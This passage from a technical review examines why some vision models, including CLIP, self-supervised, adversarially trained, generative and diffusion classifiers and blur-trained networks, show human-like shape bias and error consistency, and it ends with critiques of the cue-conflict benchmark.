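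Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the loss and the architecture interact, so that CLIP's training helps a transformer but not a ResNet. However, none of their 52 models is a transformer trained on CLIP's images with ordinary labels, so we can't tell whether the captions or the images helped the transformer. The kappa of the transformers trained on labels fell slightly when their training set grew to 14 million images. This might mean that CLIP's captions mattered, or only that 14 million ImageNet-style photographs are a poor substitute for CLIP's web images.

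Later evidence shows that captions aren't necessary for high error consistency. ViT-22B set its record after learning only from labels. But CLIP used a tenth as many images, so captions may still have made its training more efficient.

Fine-tuning on ImageNet can also reduce CLIP's shape bias. Gavrikov and colleagues report a shape bias of 59.8% for one large CLIP transformer and 32.1% for a version fine-tuned on ImageNet. From their figures, shape answers fell from about 50% of the images to 27%, while texture answers rose from 34% to 56%, so the combined share barely changed. This is consistent with narrow supervision favouring texture, but ViT-22B had a high shape bias even after fine-tuning on ImageNet.

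### The same images with and without captions

The 2021 study did not compare two models trained on the same images, one with captions and the other with labels. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) made several such comparisons in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They tested the models on natural shifts, meaning new images that differ from ImageNet's in ordinary ways, such as sketches, artworks, and household objects photographed from odd angles.

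A model that is better on ImageNet usually does better on shifted images too, so raw accuracy can't show whether it is more robust. Fang and colleagues therefore used effective robustness, the accuracy beyond what a model's ImageNet score predicts:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ is a curve fitted to ordinary ImageNet models. Most models lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs collected similarly to ImageNet. For a model that scores 75% on ImageNet, the curve predicts 63% on ImageNetV2. If the model scores 69% instead, its effective robustness is 6 points, which is roughly what OpenAI's CLIP models had.

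For their main experiment, the researchers traced 463,622 ImageNet photographs back to Flickr and recovered the titles, descriptions and tags that users had given them. One photograph of a payphone was titled "A Phone Call at Night". In 94% of cases, the text included the name of the ImageNet category. The researchers then trained a ResNet-50 on the photographs and captions using CLIP's training method, and another on the same photographs with labels.

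The caption model and the label model both fell on about the same trend line on most of the shifted sets, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from the text network of OpenAI's trained CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness. Training on captions lowered ImageNet accuracy to 31.5%, compared with 48.7% for the label model. Replacing the captions with a fixed phrase containing the label raised accuracy to 50.5%, so the extra words in the captions presumably caused the drop. Both models are weak, and the robustness comparison depends on the trend line being accurate at such low scores.

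A second experiment took the opposite approach, removing most of the language from a dataset on which CLIP training does produce effective robustness. The dataset, YFCC-15M, contains about 15 million captioned Flickr images. The researchers first trained a vision transformer on the images alone with SimCLR. They then searched the captions for ImageNet category names, which gave them labels for 11% of the images, and fine-tuned the network on those labeled images.

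| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all images and captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| SimCLR, then labels for 11% of images | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The two models had similar effective robustness, and both had more than models trained on ImageNet. The second model still depended on language because its labels came from the captions, but it had no text encoder.

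Fang and colleagues also tested the remaining differences. Rewording CLIP's classification prompts changed effective robustness only by making the model less accurate, and mixing in random answers had the same effect. Contrastive methods without text, including a later version of SimCLR, gave little or no effective robustness when trained on ImageNet. Earlier work had found that training on a random subset of the same collection changes accuracy but not effective robustness. Fang and colleagues conclude that the variety of CLIP's images explains nearly all its robustness, and that language helps mainly because captions let researchers use varied web images without labelling them by hand.

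This argument is convincing for natural shifts. It is less clear how far it applies to shape bias and error consistency, which the main experiments don't test. OpenAI had found that architecture made no difference to CLIP's robustness on natural shifts, but architecture makes a large difference to shape bias (20.8% against about 60%). The two kinds of test partly overlap, because the sketches in model-vs-human come from one of Fang and colleagues' test sets. But a model can evidently handle new photographs well and still rely on texture when shape and texture conflict.

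### Self-supervision and the SimCLR control

Self-supervision seemed a promising way to make models more human-like because people learn to recognise objects without being told the name of everything they see, and several studies had reported similarities between self-supervised networks and human perception. Geirhos and colleagues tested eight self-supervised models, all using ResNet-50 architectures and ImageNet photographs. Five of them (InsDis, MoCo, MoCoV2, PIRL and InfoMin) were within the range of ordinary supervised networks on every type of distortion. The other three, SimCLR models of different widths, did much better than the rest on images with noise, low contrast, or only fine detail.

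SimCLR's training doesn't include noise or low-contrast pictures as such, so its objective might have made it more robust to them. To test this, the researchers compared SimCLR models with supervised networks of the same width that had trained with SimCLR's crops, colour changes and blur. The supervised networks were just as robust, so the augmentation explains SimCLR's advantage, and the objective added no apparent robustness on these images.

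Self-supervision didn't make errors more human either. The eight self-supervised models had kappas between .138 and .180 with people, compared with .208 for the standard ResNet-50. These lower kappas don't show that self-supervision makes errors less human. Another ResNet-50 in the same study, also trained on ImageNet labels but by a different group, had a kappa of .178, practically the same as SimCLR's. Since two networks with the same design, training photographs and type of label differed by .03, differences of that size between other models don't mean much.

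On sketches, the self-supervised networks made largely the same errors as the supervised ones, which fits the idea that networks trained on the same photographs learn the same shortcuts. The study's regression showed no significant overall effect of objective on kappa. It did show that the effect of objective depended on training set size, but that result can only reflect CLIP, because all eight self-supervised models were trained on ImageNet.

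### What moves shape bias when the photographs stay the same

The supervised networks for the SimCLR control came from *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019), which had examined the same question for shape bias. If texture bias comes from having to tell apart 118 breeds of dog, a network that learns without labels might not develop it.

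They trained a separate ResNet-50 on ImageNet's photographs for each of several objectives, froze each network, and trained a new classifier on top with ImageNet labels. The table shows the share of cue-conflict images each network assigned to the shape category or the texture category, and the resulting shape bias.

| Training task | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
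| Predict labels | 13.5% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Predict labels, with SimCLR's augmentation | 23.1% | 34.0% | 40.4% |
| Match two altered copies (SimCLR) | 17.3% | 29.4% | 37.0% |
| Predict how far the image has been turned | 14.2% | 29.8% | 32.3% |
| Generate images (BigBiGAN) | 17.7% | 37.7% | 31.9% |
| Match eight altered copies (Exemplar) | 7.5% | 44.7% | 14.4% |

SimCLR has the highest shape bias of the self-supervised models, but the supervised network with the same augmentation scores higher. The objective does have some effect, as predicting rotation reduced texture bias in both ResNet-50 and AlexNet, perhaps because many textures look similar in any orientation. However, the rotation network gave hardly more shape answers than the ordinary one. Its shape bias rose because it gave far fewer texture answers. More of its answers matched neither cue, so it had mostly become worse at recognising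 textures.

Augmentation had a larger effect. Standard training cuts a random piece out of each photograph, sometimes as small as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. A piece this small often shows an animal's fur but not its outline, which makes texture the more reliable cue. When Hermann and colleagues used the centre of each photograph instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. They then returned to random crops and added other changes one at a time, so each row of the next table includes the changes above it.

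| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| + alterations to more of the images | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
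| + training three times as long | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

The final network classifies by shape about as often as CLIP's large transformer, but it learned from the same photographs and labels as the network in the first row. A shape bias of about 60% therefore doesn't require web images, captions or style transfer.

The accuracy on sketches, in the last column, is less encouraging. Most of the improvement came with the colour distortion, when shape bias was still only 26%. The last two changes raised shape bias by another 13.5 points but did not change accuracy on sketches.

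Texture-biased networks also carry a good deal of information about shape. Hermann and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Using AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the classifiers identified the shape category of a cue-conflict image 77.9% of the time and the texture category 65.6% of the time. For ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Shape became harder to recover in later layers. A network with a low shape bias may therefore still represent shape, and part of the bias arises where the network turns what it has detected into a label.

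### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the task but not the photographs. For each photograph, an algorithm searches for the pixel change, within a small limit $\varepsilon$, that will mislead the network most, and the network learns to give the right label anyway. Geirhos and colleagues tested five ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different values of $\varepsilon$. The network with $\varepsilon = 0$ had ordinary training, and its kappa is the .178 mentioned above.

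| $\varepsilon$ | OOD accuracy | Kappa with humans |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.5% | .178 |
| 0.5 | 55.1% | .203 |
| 1 | 54.7% | .224 |
| 3 | 53.0% | .239 |
| 5 | 50.1% | .240 |

Shape bias rose with every increase in $\varepsilon$, and the networks trained with the largest $\varepsilon$ had a stronger shape bias than nearly all the other models in the study. This is presumably because small pixel changes can disguise a faint local pattern more easily than an outline, which makes outlines the more reliable cue.

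But these networks were no better at recognising distorted pictures. Their accuracy hardly changed at low $\varepsilon$ and fell at higher $\varepsilon$. Geirhos and colleagues report that turning a picture by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%. Making networks more resistant to tiny, carefully chosen changes seems to make them less resistant to large, ordinary ones.

This is the clearest case in which changing the training task made a model's errors more human while the photographs stayed the same. The network with the largest $\varepsilon$ has the same kappa as BiT-M's ResNet-50, which trained on ten times as many photographs and is 15 points more accurate. This case also shows that shape bias and error consistency can both increase without any gain in robustness. The average doesn't show on which images the errors became more human. The rise of .062 in kappa is only about twice the difference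 between two ordinary ResNet-50 networks, but kappa increased at every step within a single series, which makes chance an unlikely explanation.

### Two billion images without captions

The self-supervised models of 2021 learned from ImageNet, while CLIP learned from the web. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) removed this difference by training both kinds of model on the same two billion web images from MetaCLIP, an open collection modelled on CLIP's training data. The CLIP models also got the captions. The self-supervised models, called Web-DINO, used DINOv2's method, which trains a network to produce matching outputs for different views of an image. Both families ranged from one to seven billion parameters.

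The researchers tested the image networks mainly on visual question answering. They froze each network, connected it to the same language model (Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters), and gave all the pairs the same further training. The pairs then answered questions about pictures from 16 benchmarks covering general content, knowledge, visual detail, and reading text and charts.

CLIP did better than Web-DINO at smaller model sizes but stopped improving at about three billion parameters. Web-DINO kept improving and did better on average from five billion parameters. It was strongest on questions about visual detail, while CLIP remained somewhat better at text and charts. Web-DINO models also beat MetaCLIP's own models at standard tasks such as classifying ImageNet photographs and estimating depth.

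Self-supervision needed the varied web images to do this well. When Fan and colleagues trained Web-DINO on ImageNet instead, the models were worse on every measure, and making them larger didn't help. Larger models also did better when trained on the web images with a different self-supervised method, which hides parts of an image and has the model fill them in.

Like the results of Fang and colleagues, these results show that much of the apparent benefit of language came from the images that language makes it easy to collect. The two billion images all had captions already, so language may still have influenced which ones were in the collection. But good answers to questions about pictures are not evidence of human-like errors. To isolate the effect of captions on human likeness, researchers would need to run these matched models on the cue-conflict images and on model-vs-human, and the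 published evidence for Web-DINO comes from other tests.

### Adding a language model

Vision-language models use language more directly. They pass the output of an image network, often CLIP's, to a large language model, which answers questions about the picture. Gavrikov and colleagues tested such models from 2023 and 2024 on the cue-conflict images, asking them to choose among the 16 categories in one task and to describe the picture briefly in another.

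Most of the models went by shape more often than by texture. Shape bias averaged 61.6% when they chose a category and 63.9% when they wrote a description. Many scored above the roughly 60% of CLIP's large transformer, but this doesn't show that the language model adds shape bias, because not all of them use that version of CLIP. When Gavrikov and colleagues compared 11 of the models with the image networks they use, five had a higher shape bias than their image network and six a lower one. Only four of the differences were statistically significant, two in each direction, and they ranged from −9.5 to +7.4 points.

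The vision-language models also made largely the same errors as their image networks. Kappa between a vision-language model and its own image network ranged from .51 to .79 on the cue-conflict images, well above the average between two people. In LLaVA, one of the models, the first stage of training adjusts only a small network that connects the image network to the language model. LLaVA's shape bias in descriptions was already 61.8% after this stage, and it was 61.4% after the language model had also been trained.

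Language can still influence whether a model relies on shape or texture. Gavrikov and colleagues asked the models to identify either "the primary shape" or "the primary texture", and had another language model search for more effective prompts. For InternVL-Chat 1.1, the most responsive model, shape bias ranged from 49% to 72% with little change in accuracy. It was 68% with a neutral prompt, so prompts could lower it by about 19 points but raise it by only about 4. Because the search optimised the prompts on the same images used to test them, this range shows what is possible rather than what a user should expect.

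People respond to instructions similarly. In the original cue-conflict experiment, telling participants to go by texture lowered their shape bias only to about 70%.

The size of the language model made no clear difference to shape bias. When the models chose a category, shape bias fell from 59.2% to 56.0% in the LLaVA-NeXT family as the language model grew from 7 to 34 billion parameters, but rose from 61.4% to 64.1% in the earlier LLaVA 1.5 as it grew from 7 to 13 billion. GPT-4V, probably the most capable model in the study, had one of the lowest values, 47.9%, though it refused to answer about a tenth of the questions.

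Changing the images affected shape bias much more than changing the prompt did. Adding random noise to the images raised InternVL-Chat 1.1's shape bias to 91.7%, close to the human level. Cutting them into small squares and shuffling the squares lowered it to 6.1%. Both changes made the model less accurate.

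## Are generative models more humanlike because of their objective or their blurred input?

Blurred input is the likelier explanation for Imagen, the generative model with the most human-like errors. Imagen takes pictures of only 64 by 64 pixels, and an ordinary CLIP model's errors on similarly blurred pictures are even more human-like than Imagen's. Other generative models take larger pictures and still have a high shape bias, which nobody has fully explained. There is separate evidence that a generative objective makes classifiers rely less on shortcuts, and blur can't explain all of it.

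### How a diffusion model classifies

A text-to-image model turns a caption into a picture, but researchers can also use it as a classifier by finding the caption that makes a given picture most probable. If all labels are equally likely beforehand, then by Bayes' rule this caption also names the most probable label. Ordinary classifiers, which learn only to predict the label from the picture, are called discriminative.

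Imagen and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models. In training, the network gets a picture covered in random noise, along with its caption, and learns to recover the clean picture. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) used this ability to classify pictures in four steps:

1. Add random noise to the picture.
2. Have the model remove the noise once for each category, with a prompt such as "A bad photo of a dog".
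3. Measure how far each reconstruction is from the original picture.
4. Repeat this with different amounts of noise and choose the category with the smallest average error.

In symbols, the chosen label is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_{y}\; \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\Big[\, w_t\, \lVert x - \tilde{x}(x_t, y, t)\rVert^2 \Big]$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $x_t$ is the picture with random noise $\epsilon$ added at strength $t$ (from 0 to 1), and $\tilde{x}$ is the model's reconstruction under label $y$. The weight $w_t = e^{-7t}$ makes errors under light noise count more, so an error at strength 0.1 counts about 16 times as much as the same error at 0.5. The average error approximates how improbable the picture is under that label. The method is far too slow to be practical because every category needs its own reconstructions.

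The third model in the study, Parti, turns a picture into a sequence of symbols and predicts them one at a time instead of using diffusion. This lets it directly calculate the probability of the picture under each label.

### The 2023 results

Jaini and colleagues tested all three models on the 17 image sets of the model-vs-human benchmark. None of the models was trained for classification.

| Model | Input size (pixels a side) | Shape bias | OOD accuracy | Kappa with humans |
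|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 64 | 99% | 71% | .31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 512 | 93% | 69% | .26 |
| Parti | 256 | 92% | 58% | .23 |
| CLIP, one prompt | 224 | 80% | 55% | .26 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts | 224 | 57% | 71% | .28 |
| ViT-22B | 384 | 87% | 80% | .26 |

All three generative models have a shape bias within or above the 92% to 99% range of individual people. But only Imagen stands out in error consistency. Stable Diffusion has the same kappa as ViT-22B, and Parti's is lower than CLIP's. On the cue-conflict images alone, though, the generative models' errors were more like people's than like the discriminative models'.

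The two CLIP rows differ only in their text prompts. CLIP normally averages 80 prompts for each category name, while the generative models used one. With a single prompt, CLIP's shape bias is 80%, so Stable Diffusion's lead shrinks from 36 points to 13 in this fairer comparison. CLIP's accuracy also drops by 16 points, making this another case in which shape bias rises without better recognition.

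Jaini and colleagues examined whether the diffusion process caused the high shape bias. The reconstructed pictures usually had little texture, which suggested that removing noise makes a model attend to coarse structure. Across 60 models, those better at recognising blurred pictures tended to have a higher shape bias (a correlation of .59). To test this idea, the researchers trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with diffusion-style noise added to the photographs. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, or to 78% when the test pictures had noise too.

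This experiment supports noise as a cause of shape bias and counts against the generative objective, because the ResNet-50 was still an ordinary classifier. But noise doesn't explain Imagen's error consistency. With noise in both training and testing, the network's accuracy fell to 43% and its kappa to .18, below the .21 of an ordinary ResNet-50. With noise only in training, kappa rose to .24. Training noise also can't explain Parti's shape bias, because Parti isn't a diffusion model.

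Jaini and colleagues also tested two models that generate captions from pictures rather than pictures from captions. Both had a higher shape bias than most discriminative models but a lower one than Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti. Generative training may have raised their shape bias, but so may just as easily the nine billion captioned images they were trained on. The researchers acknowledged that their models differed in size, training data and input resolution, and couldn't attribute the results to any single factor.

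### Blurring the input of an ordinary model

Imagen normally generates an image of 64 by 64 pixels and then enlarges it with two further networks. Jaini and colleagues used only the first stage, so they had to shrink every test image to that size. Shrinking an image acts as a low-pass filter, which keeps coarse changes in brightness and removes fine ones, including most texture.

Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, tested whether this step could explain Imagen's results. They changed only the test pictures given to OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, an open CLIP model, and did not train it further. In one version, they shrank each picture to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged it again. In another, they applied a Gaussian blur of width $\sigma = 2.5$ pixels, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings.

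| Observer | Kappa with humans | Shape bias | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | .43 | 96% | 72% |
| Imagen | .31 | 99% | 71% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | .28 | 60% | 78% |
| the same, shrunk to 64 × 64 | .35 | 91% | 75% |
| the same, blurred ($\sigma$ = 2.5) | .37 | 96% | 72% |
| the same, with a learned filter | .38 | 95% | 73% |

Shrinking the pictures gave a discriminative model a higher kappa than Imagen's, so human-like errors at this level don't require a generative objective. That model's shape bias is still eight points below Imagen's, but more blur raises shape bias further, and the single prompt may also have helped Imagen, as it helped CLIP.

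The Gaussian blur closes .09 of the .15 gap in kappa between the ordinary model and people. Part of the improvement may come from the blur lowering the model's accuracy to exactly the human average, since two observers with equal accuracy can reach a higher kappa. Wolff and colleagues also find that a model can't maximise both accuracy and kappa on this benchmark. But similar accuracy doesn't guarantee a high kappa. Imagen, Stable Diffusion and CLIP with 80 prompts are all within three points of people's accuracy, and none has a kappa above .31.

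Almost every other model tested also improved, including ResNet, BiT-M, SWSL and Noisy Student. With a slightly stronger blur, a standard ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 80%, about the same as the ResNet-50 Jaini and colleagues had retrained with noise. Shape bias kept rising as the blur got stronger, while kappa usually rose to a peak and then fell. Removing coarse structure instead of fine detail made the CLIP model much less accurate and gave it a low kappa.

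Many filters besides blur might help, so Wolff and colleagues also had an algorithm search for the best one. Any picture can be broken down into striped patterns of different widths and directions, and a filter sets how much of each pattern to keep. The algorithm adjusted 12,544 of these settings while the CLIP model stayed fixed. It pushed the model's answer towards the correct category when a right answer would best match the human responses, and otherwise towards the wrong category that the model scored highest. The search started with a filter that kept nearly everything and ended with one that kept mainly the coarse patterns.

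The learned filter's kappa of .38 is probably slightly too high, because the researchers tested the filter on the same pictures they used to train it. They had fewer than 12,000 pictures and needed all of them for training. They limited overfitting by favouring smooth filters with few large settings. The result is still useful because the search could have produced other kinds of filter, but the one it produced barely improves on simple blur.

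### Why would blur make errors more human?

People in the benchmark experiments saw each picture for 200 ms, and human vision also filters out fine detail at such short exposures. Vision scientists describe this with the contrast sensitivity function, which gives the faintest stripes a person can detect at each stripe width. People are most sensitive to stripes of medium width when they have unlimited viewing time, but very short exposures shift the peak to broad stripes, making the function look more like a low-pass filter.

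Wolff and colleagues calculated the contrast sensitivity function for 200 ms from a 1979 model fitted to human measurements. The Gaussian blur that fitted it best was about 2.5 pixels wide, the same width that gave the highest kappa. When they used the function as the filter, kappa was .365, statistically indistinguishable from the result for the best blur. This suggests that some of the earlier disagreement between models and people arose because models had access to detail that people could hardly see.

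The match relies on the 1979 model rather than a direct measurement of what the benchmark's participants saw. That model describes moving or flickering stripes, so the researchers had to adapt it to pictures that appear and disappear abruptly. They also gave more weight to broad stripes when judging the fit, because natural pictures contain more contrast at that scale.

The blur experiment also can't show how well models would match people who have more time to look. People would then see finer detail, so the best filter would presumably be different. This is difficult to test because people with more time make few errors, a larger share of those errors comes from lapses of attention, and people move their eyes around the picture. Wolff and colleagues therefore didn't test longer viewing times. They also didn't test whether blur makes a model's internal activity more like the brain's.

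They also didn't test Stable Diffusion or Parti. These models take larger pictures than CLIP does, so shrinking can't explain their shape biases of 93% and 92%. Jaini and colleagues found that both models did better than Imagen on pictures that contain only fine detail, so both can evidently use that detail, even though Stable Diffusion first compresses each picture into a smaller code, which might remove some texture. The generative objective may therefore contribute to shape bias, although these models also differ from CLIP in their training data and architecture.

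### Training on an infant's view of the world

Blur can also be part of training. Newborns see a blurred, low-contrast world with little colour, and their vision sharpens over years, while networks normally train on sharp pictures from the start. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, combined measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 into a training schedule with three parts:

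- **Sharpness:** blur is strong at first and fades as the simulated age increases.
- **Contrast:** the procedure breaks the picture into striped patterns and deletes those that are too faint for the simulated age.
- **Colour:** pictures start out grey, and full colour returns gradually.

The researchers trained ResNet-50 networks to predict labels for EcoSet's 1.5 million photographs and for a smaller version with 280,000. Each pass through the training pictures represented one, two or four months of life. Fewer months per pass meant slower simulated development, so the network received more poor-quality pictures.

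| Training | Shape bias, 280,000 images | Shape bias, 1.5 million images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32% | 34% |
| Four months per pass | 73% | 70% |
| Two months per pass | 82% | 83% |
| One month per pass | 94% | 90% |

These are medians over the 16 categories, so they aren't strictly comparable with figures that pool all the answers. Even so, the slowest schedule produced a shape bias about as high as ViT-22B's 87%, using less than a thousandth of the images. It also worked with ImageNet photographs and with other architectures, and a similar pattern appeared in networks trained with SimCLR. A near-human shape bias therefore doesn't require web-scale data or a generative objective.

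This training can reduce accuracy, though. On the larger collection, the two-month schedule lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 4.3 points, while the four-month schedule raised it from 63.0% to 65.0%. Lu and colleagues chose the settings by comparing accuracy and shape bias on the smaller collection and kept them for the others. The networks had about twice the ordinary network's accuracy under strong noise, blur and weather effects. The main experiments don't measure error consistency, so it isn't clear whether this training also makes errors more humanlike.

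Blur did little by itself here. Networks trained with only the sharpness schedule had a shape bias of 41%, compared with 73% for the contrast schedule alone and 85% for all three parts. This is compatible with the large effect of blur on CLIP, because Lu and colleagues tested their networks on sharp pictures, where fine texture was available again, whereas Wolff and colleagues removed fine texture from the test pictures. The contrast schedule may also work partly as a low-pass filter, since the faintest patterns in natural photographs are mostly fine ones.

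The order of the pictures also mattered. Networks that saw the same mixture of degraded pictures, but with the simulated ages shuffled, ended up with a lower shape bias than networks that followed the natural order.

### Do generative classifiers avoid shortcuts?

A model can have human-like errors without a generative objective, but Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) argue in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* that the objective still discourages shortcuts. Once a discriminative classifier finds a cue that gives the right label for most training examples, its loss on those examples is close to zero, so they provide almost no signal for learning other features. The classifier then tends to memorise the exceptions. A generative classifier has to predict the whole input from the label, so one predictive cue is not enough. It learns other features too, and can give more weight to those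 that match the label more consistently.

Li and colleagues compared the two approaches on five benchmarks, training every classifier from scratch. They compared diffusion models with ResNets on images, and a small generative language model with a transformer that predicts labels on text. In the table, "usual" is accuracy on data like the training data. "Shifted" is accuracy on the group of examples where the classifier does worst or, for the tissue slides, on slides from a new hospital.

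| Task | Ordinary, usual | Ordinary, shifted | Generative, usual | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land or water bird (Waterbirds) | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| Blond hair or not (CelebA) | 92.4% | 50.5% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon17) | 95.2% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 51.1% | 27.5% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 90.6% | 53.3% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

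In Waterbirds, the background usually matches the type of bird, so a classifier can succeed in training by recognising water. In CelebA, few of the blond people are men, so a classifier can use gender as a cue for hair colour. The generative classifiers did better on the shifted data in all five tasks, though their lead over other remedies was sometimes small. On CelebA, for example, the generative classifier reached 69.4%, while a discriminative classifier trained with equal numbers from each class reached 68.9%.

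The text experiment allows the cleanest comparison. A generative language model can classify a comment if a label such as "toxic" comes first and the model then predicts the words that follow. For a comment with words $x_1, \dots, x_n$, its score for label $y$ is

$$\log p(x \mid y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, y)$$

The model calculates this score for each label, and the label with the higher score is its prediction. Li and colleagues then trained the same architecture with the label at the end, so it learned to predict the words without the label and then the label from the words.

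| Training objective on CivilComments | Usual accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the label from the words | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| Predict the words, then the label | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| Predict the words from the label | 79.8% | 61.4% |

Learning to predict the text helped the worst group only when the text depended on the label. Language models normally give an answer after reading a text, as in the second row, so this result doesn't mean that ordinary language models avoid shortcuts because they are generative. The improvement also came with a drop of almost 12 points in accuracy on usual comments. Measurements during training supported the proposed mechanism. For examples that fit the shortcut, the learning signal quickly vanished in the discriminative model but persisted in the generative one.

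Blur can't explain the text result, since text has no fine visual detail to remove. It also probably doesn't explain the results on Waterbirds and CelebA, whose shortcuts are large enough to survive blurring. The image models did work on compressed pictures. But when Li and colleagues replaced the pretrained compression with a simpler method, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, still far above the ordinary classifier's 32.2%, and accuracy on slides from the new hospital rose. The claim about shortcuts therefore doesn't depend on Imagen's human-like errors, and Li and colleagues didn't measure shape bias or error consistency.

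### When the advantage fails

Li and colleagues used a simple simulation to find out when generative classifiers lose their advantage. They compared logistic regression, a discriminative method, with linear discriminant analysis, a generative one. Each example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and three kinds of feature. The core feature equals $y$ plus random variation with standard deviation $\sigma$. The shortcut equals $y$ times a constant $B$ in 90% of examples and has the opposite sign in the rest. About a thousand other features are noise.

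With unlimited data, the generative method weights each feature here by the difference between its averages for the two labels, divided by its variance within a label. If $B$ is 1 and $\sigma$ is 0.15, the core feature's weight is 2/0.0225, or about 89, and the shortcut's is 1.6/0.36, or about 4.4, so the shortcut hardly counts. If $\sigma$ rises to 0.6, the core feature's weight drops to about 5.6, and the two features matter almost equally.

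The simulations showed the same pattern with limited data. At $\sigma$ = 0.15, the generative method put almost no weight on the shortcut after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. At $\sigma$ = 0.6, the generative method did worse than logistic regression on both usual and shifted data. It also did worse when the noise features varied little, because logistic regression then had less to overfit. A generative classifier gives more weight to consistent features, which only helps if the intended feature is more consistent than the shortcut.

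Model size also matters. On the tissue slides, a smaller generative classifier did much better at the new hospital than one 5.5 times as large, probably because the larger one overfitted. For text, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues trained generative and discriminative transformers from scratch on nine datasets in *Generative or Discriminative?* (2025). With 12 layers, the generative models did better than the discriminative ones when there was little training data. With one layer, all the models were close to guessing on small datasets, and only the discriminative model kept improving as the data grew. These scores measure ordinary classification rather than reliance on shortcuts, but they suggest that a model needs enough capacity to benefit from learning the whole input.

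Generative classifiers can have their own shortcuts. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) compared Stable Diffusion 2 with OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, which uses the same text encoder. The diffusion model was better at assigning colours to the right object. In pictures of two fruits with natural colours, it gave the named fruit the other fruit's colour 64% of the time, compared with 87% for CLIP. But the diffusion model was more easily misled by the largest object in a picture and by word order in the prompt, and its accuracy fell much further when the background changed.

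This seems to conflict with the Waterbirds result, where the generative classifier depended less on the background. However, Li and colleagues trained both classifiers on the same labelled birds, while Fathi and colleagues compared two models pretrained on captioned images, without training either on the test categories. The denoising error also adds up over the whole image, so a large background can outweigh a small object.

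## Does a high shape bias show that a model recognises whole shapes?

A high shape bias does not by itself show that a model recognises whole shapes. A model can raise its shape bias by getting worse at textures, and some training methods that raise the score do little to help it recognise whole shapes. Large transformers trained on web images still do much better than ordinary ImageNet networks on newer tests that measure shape recognition more directly, so part of the progress is real. But vision-language models from 2024 and 2025 missed most of the shapes in one of these tests, although people found them easily.

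### How the score can rise without better shape recognition

Shape bias leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. A model with 10 shape answers, no texture answers and 1,190 other answers would therefore score 100%, above the human average of 95.9%, even though it recognised the shape in fewer than 1% of the images.

A model's shape bias also depends on how often it gives texture answers, because the score is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers. Suppose a model gives 300 shape answers and 600 texture answers, a shape bias of 33%. If further training makes it rely less on texture, so that it gives only 100 texture answers, its shape bias rises to 75% with the same 300 shape answers. Blurring the test pictures raised OpenCLIP's score from 60% to 96%, although a model can't learn anything about shape from this change.

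Another problem, described by Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, is that the benchmark considers only a few of the 1,000 categories an ImageNet network chooses among. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", it can get credit for "cat". Across a set of ImageNet CNNs, this restriction raised the average share of shape answers from 4% to 20%, and of texture answers from 21% to 30%. It affects the ratio less. ResNet-50's shape bias is 19% with all 1,000 categories and 22% with the restricted set. So the low shares of shape and texture answers without the restriction mainly show that the images are very hard for networks to recognise at all.

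### Problems with the images

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, make three objections to the cue-conflict experiment:

- The texture cue contains more than texture, because style transfer also carries over colour and pieces of outline.
- Style transfer covers the background as well as the object, which gives the texture category more of the picture.
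- People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

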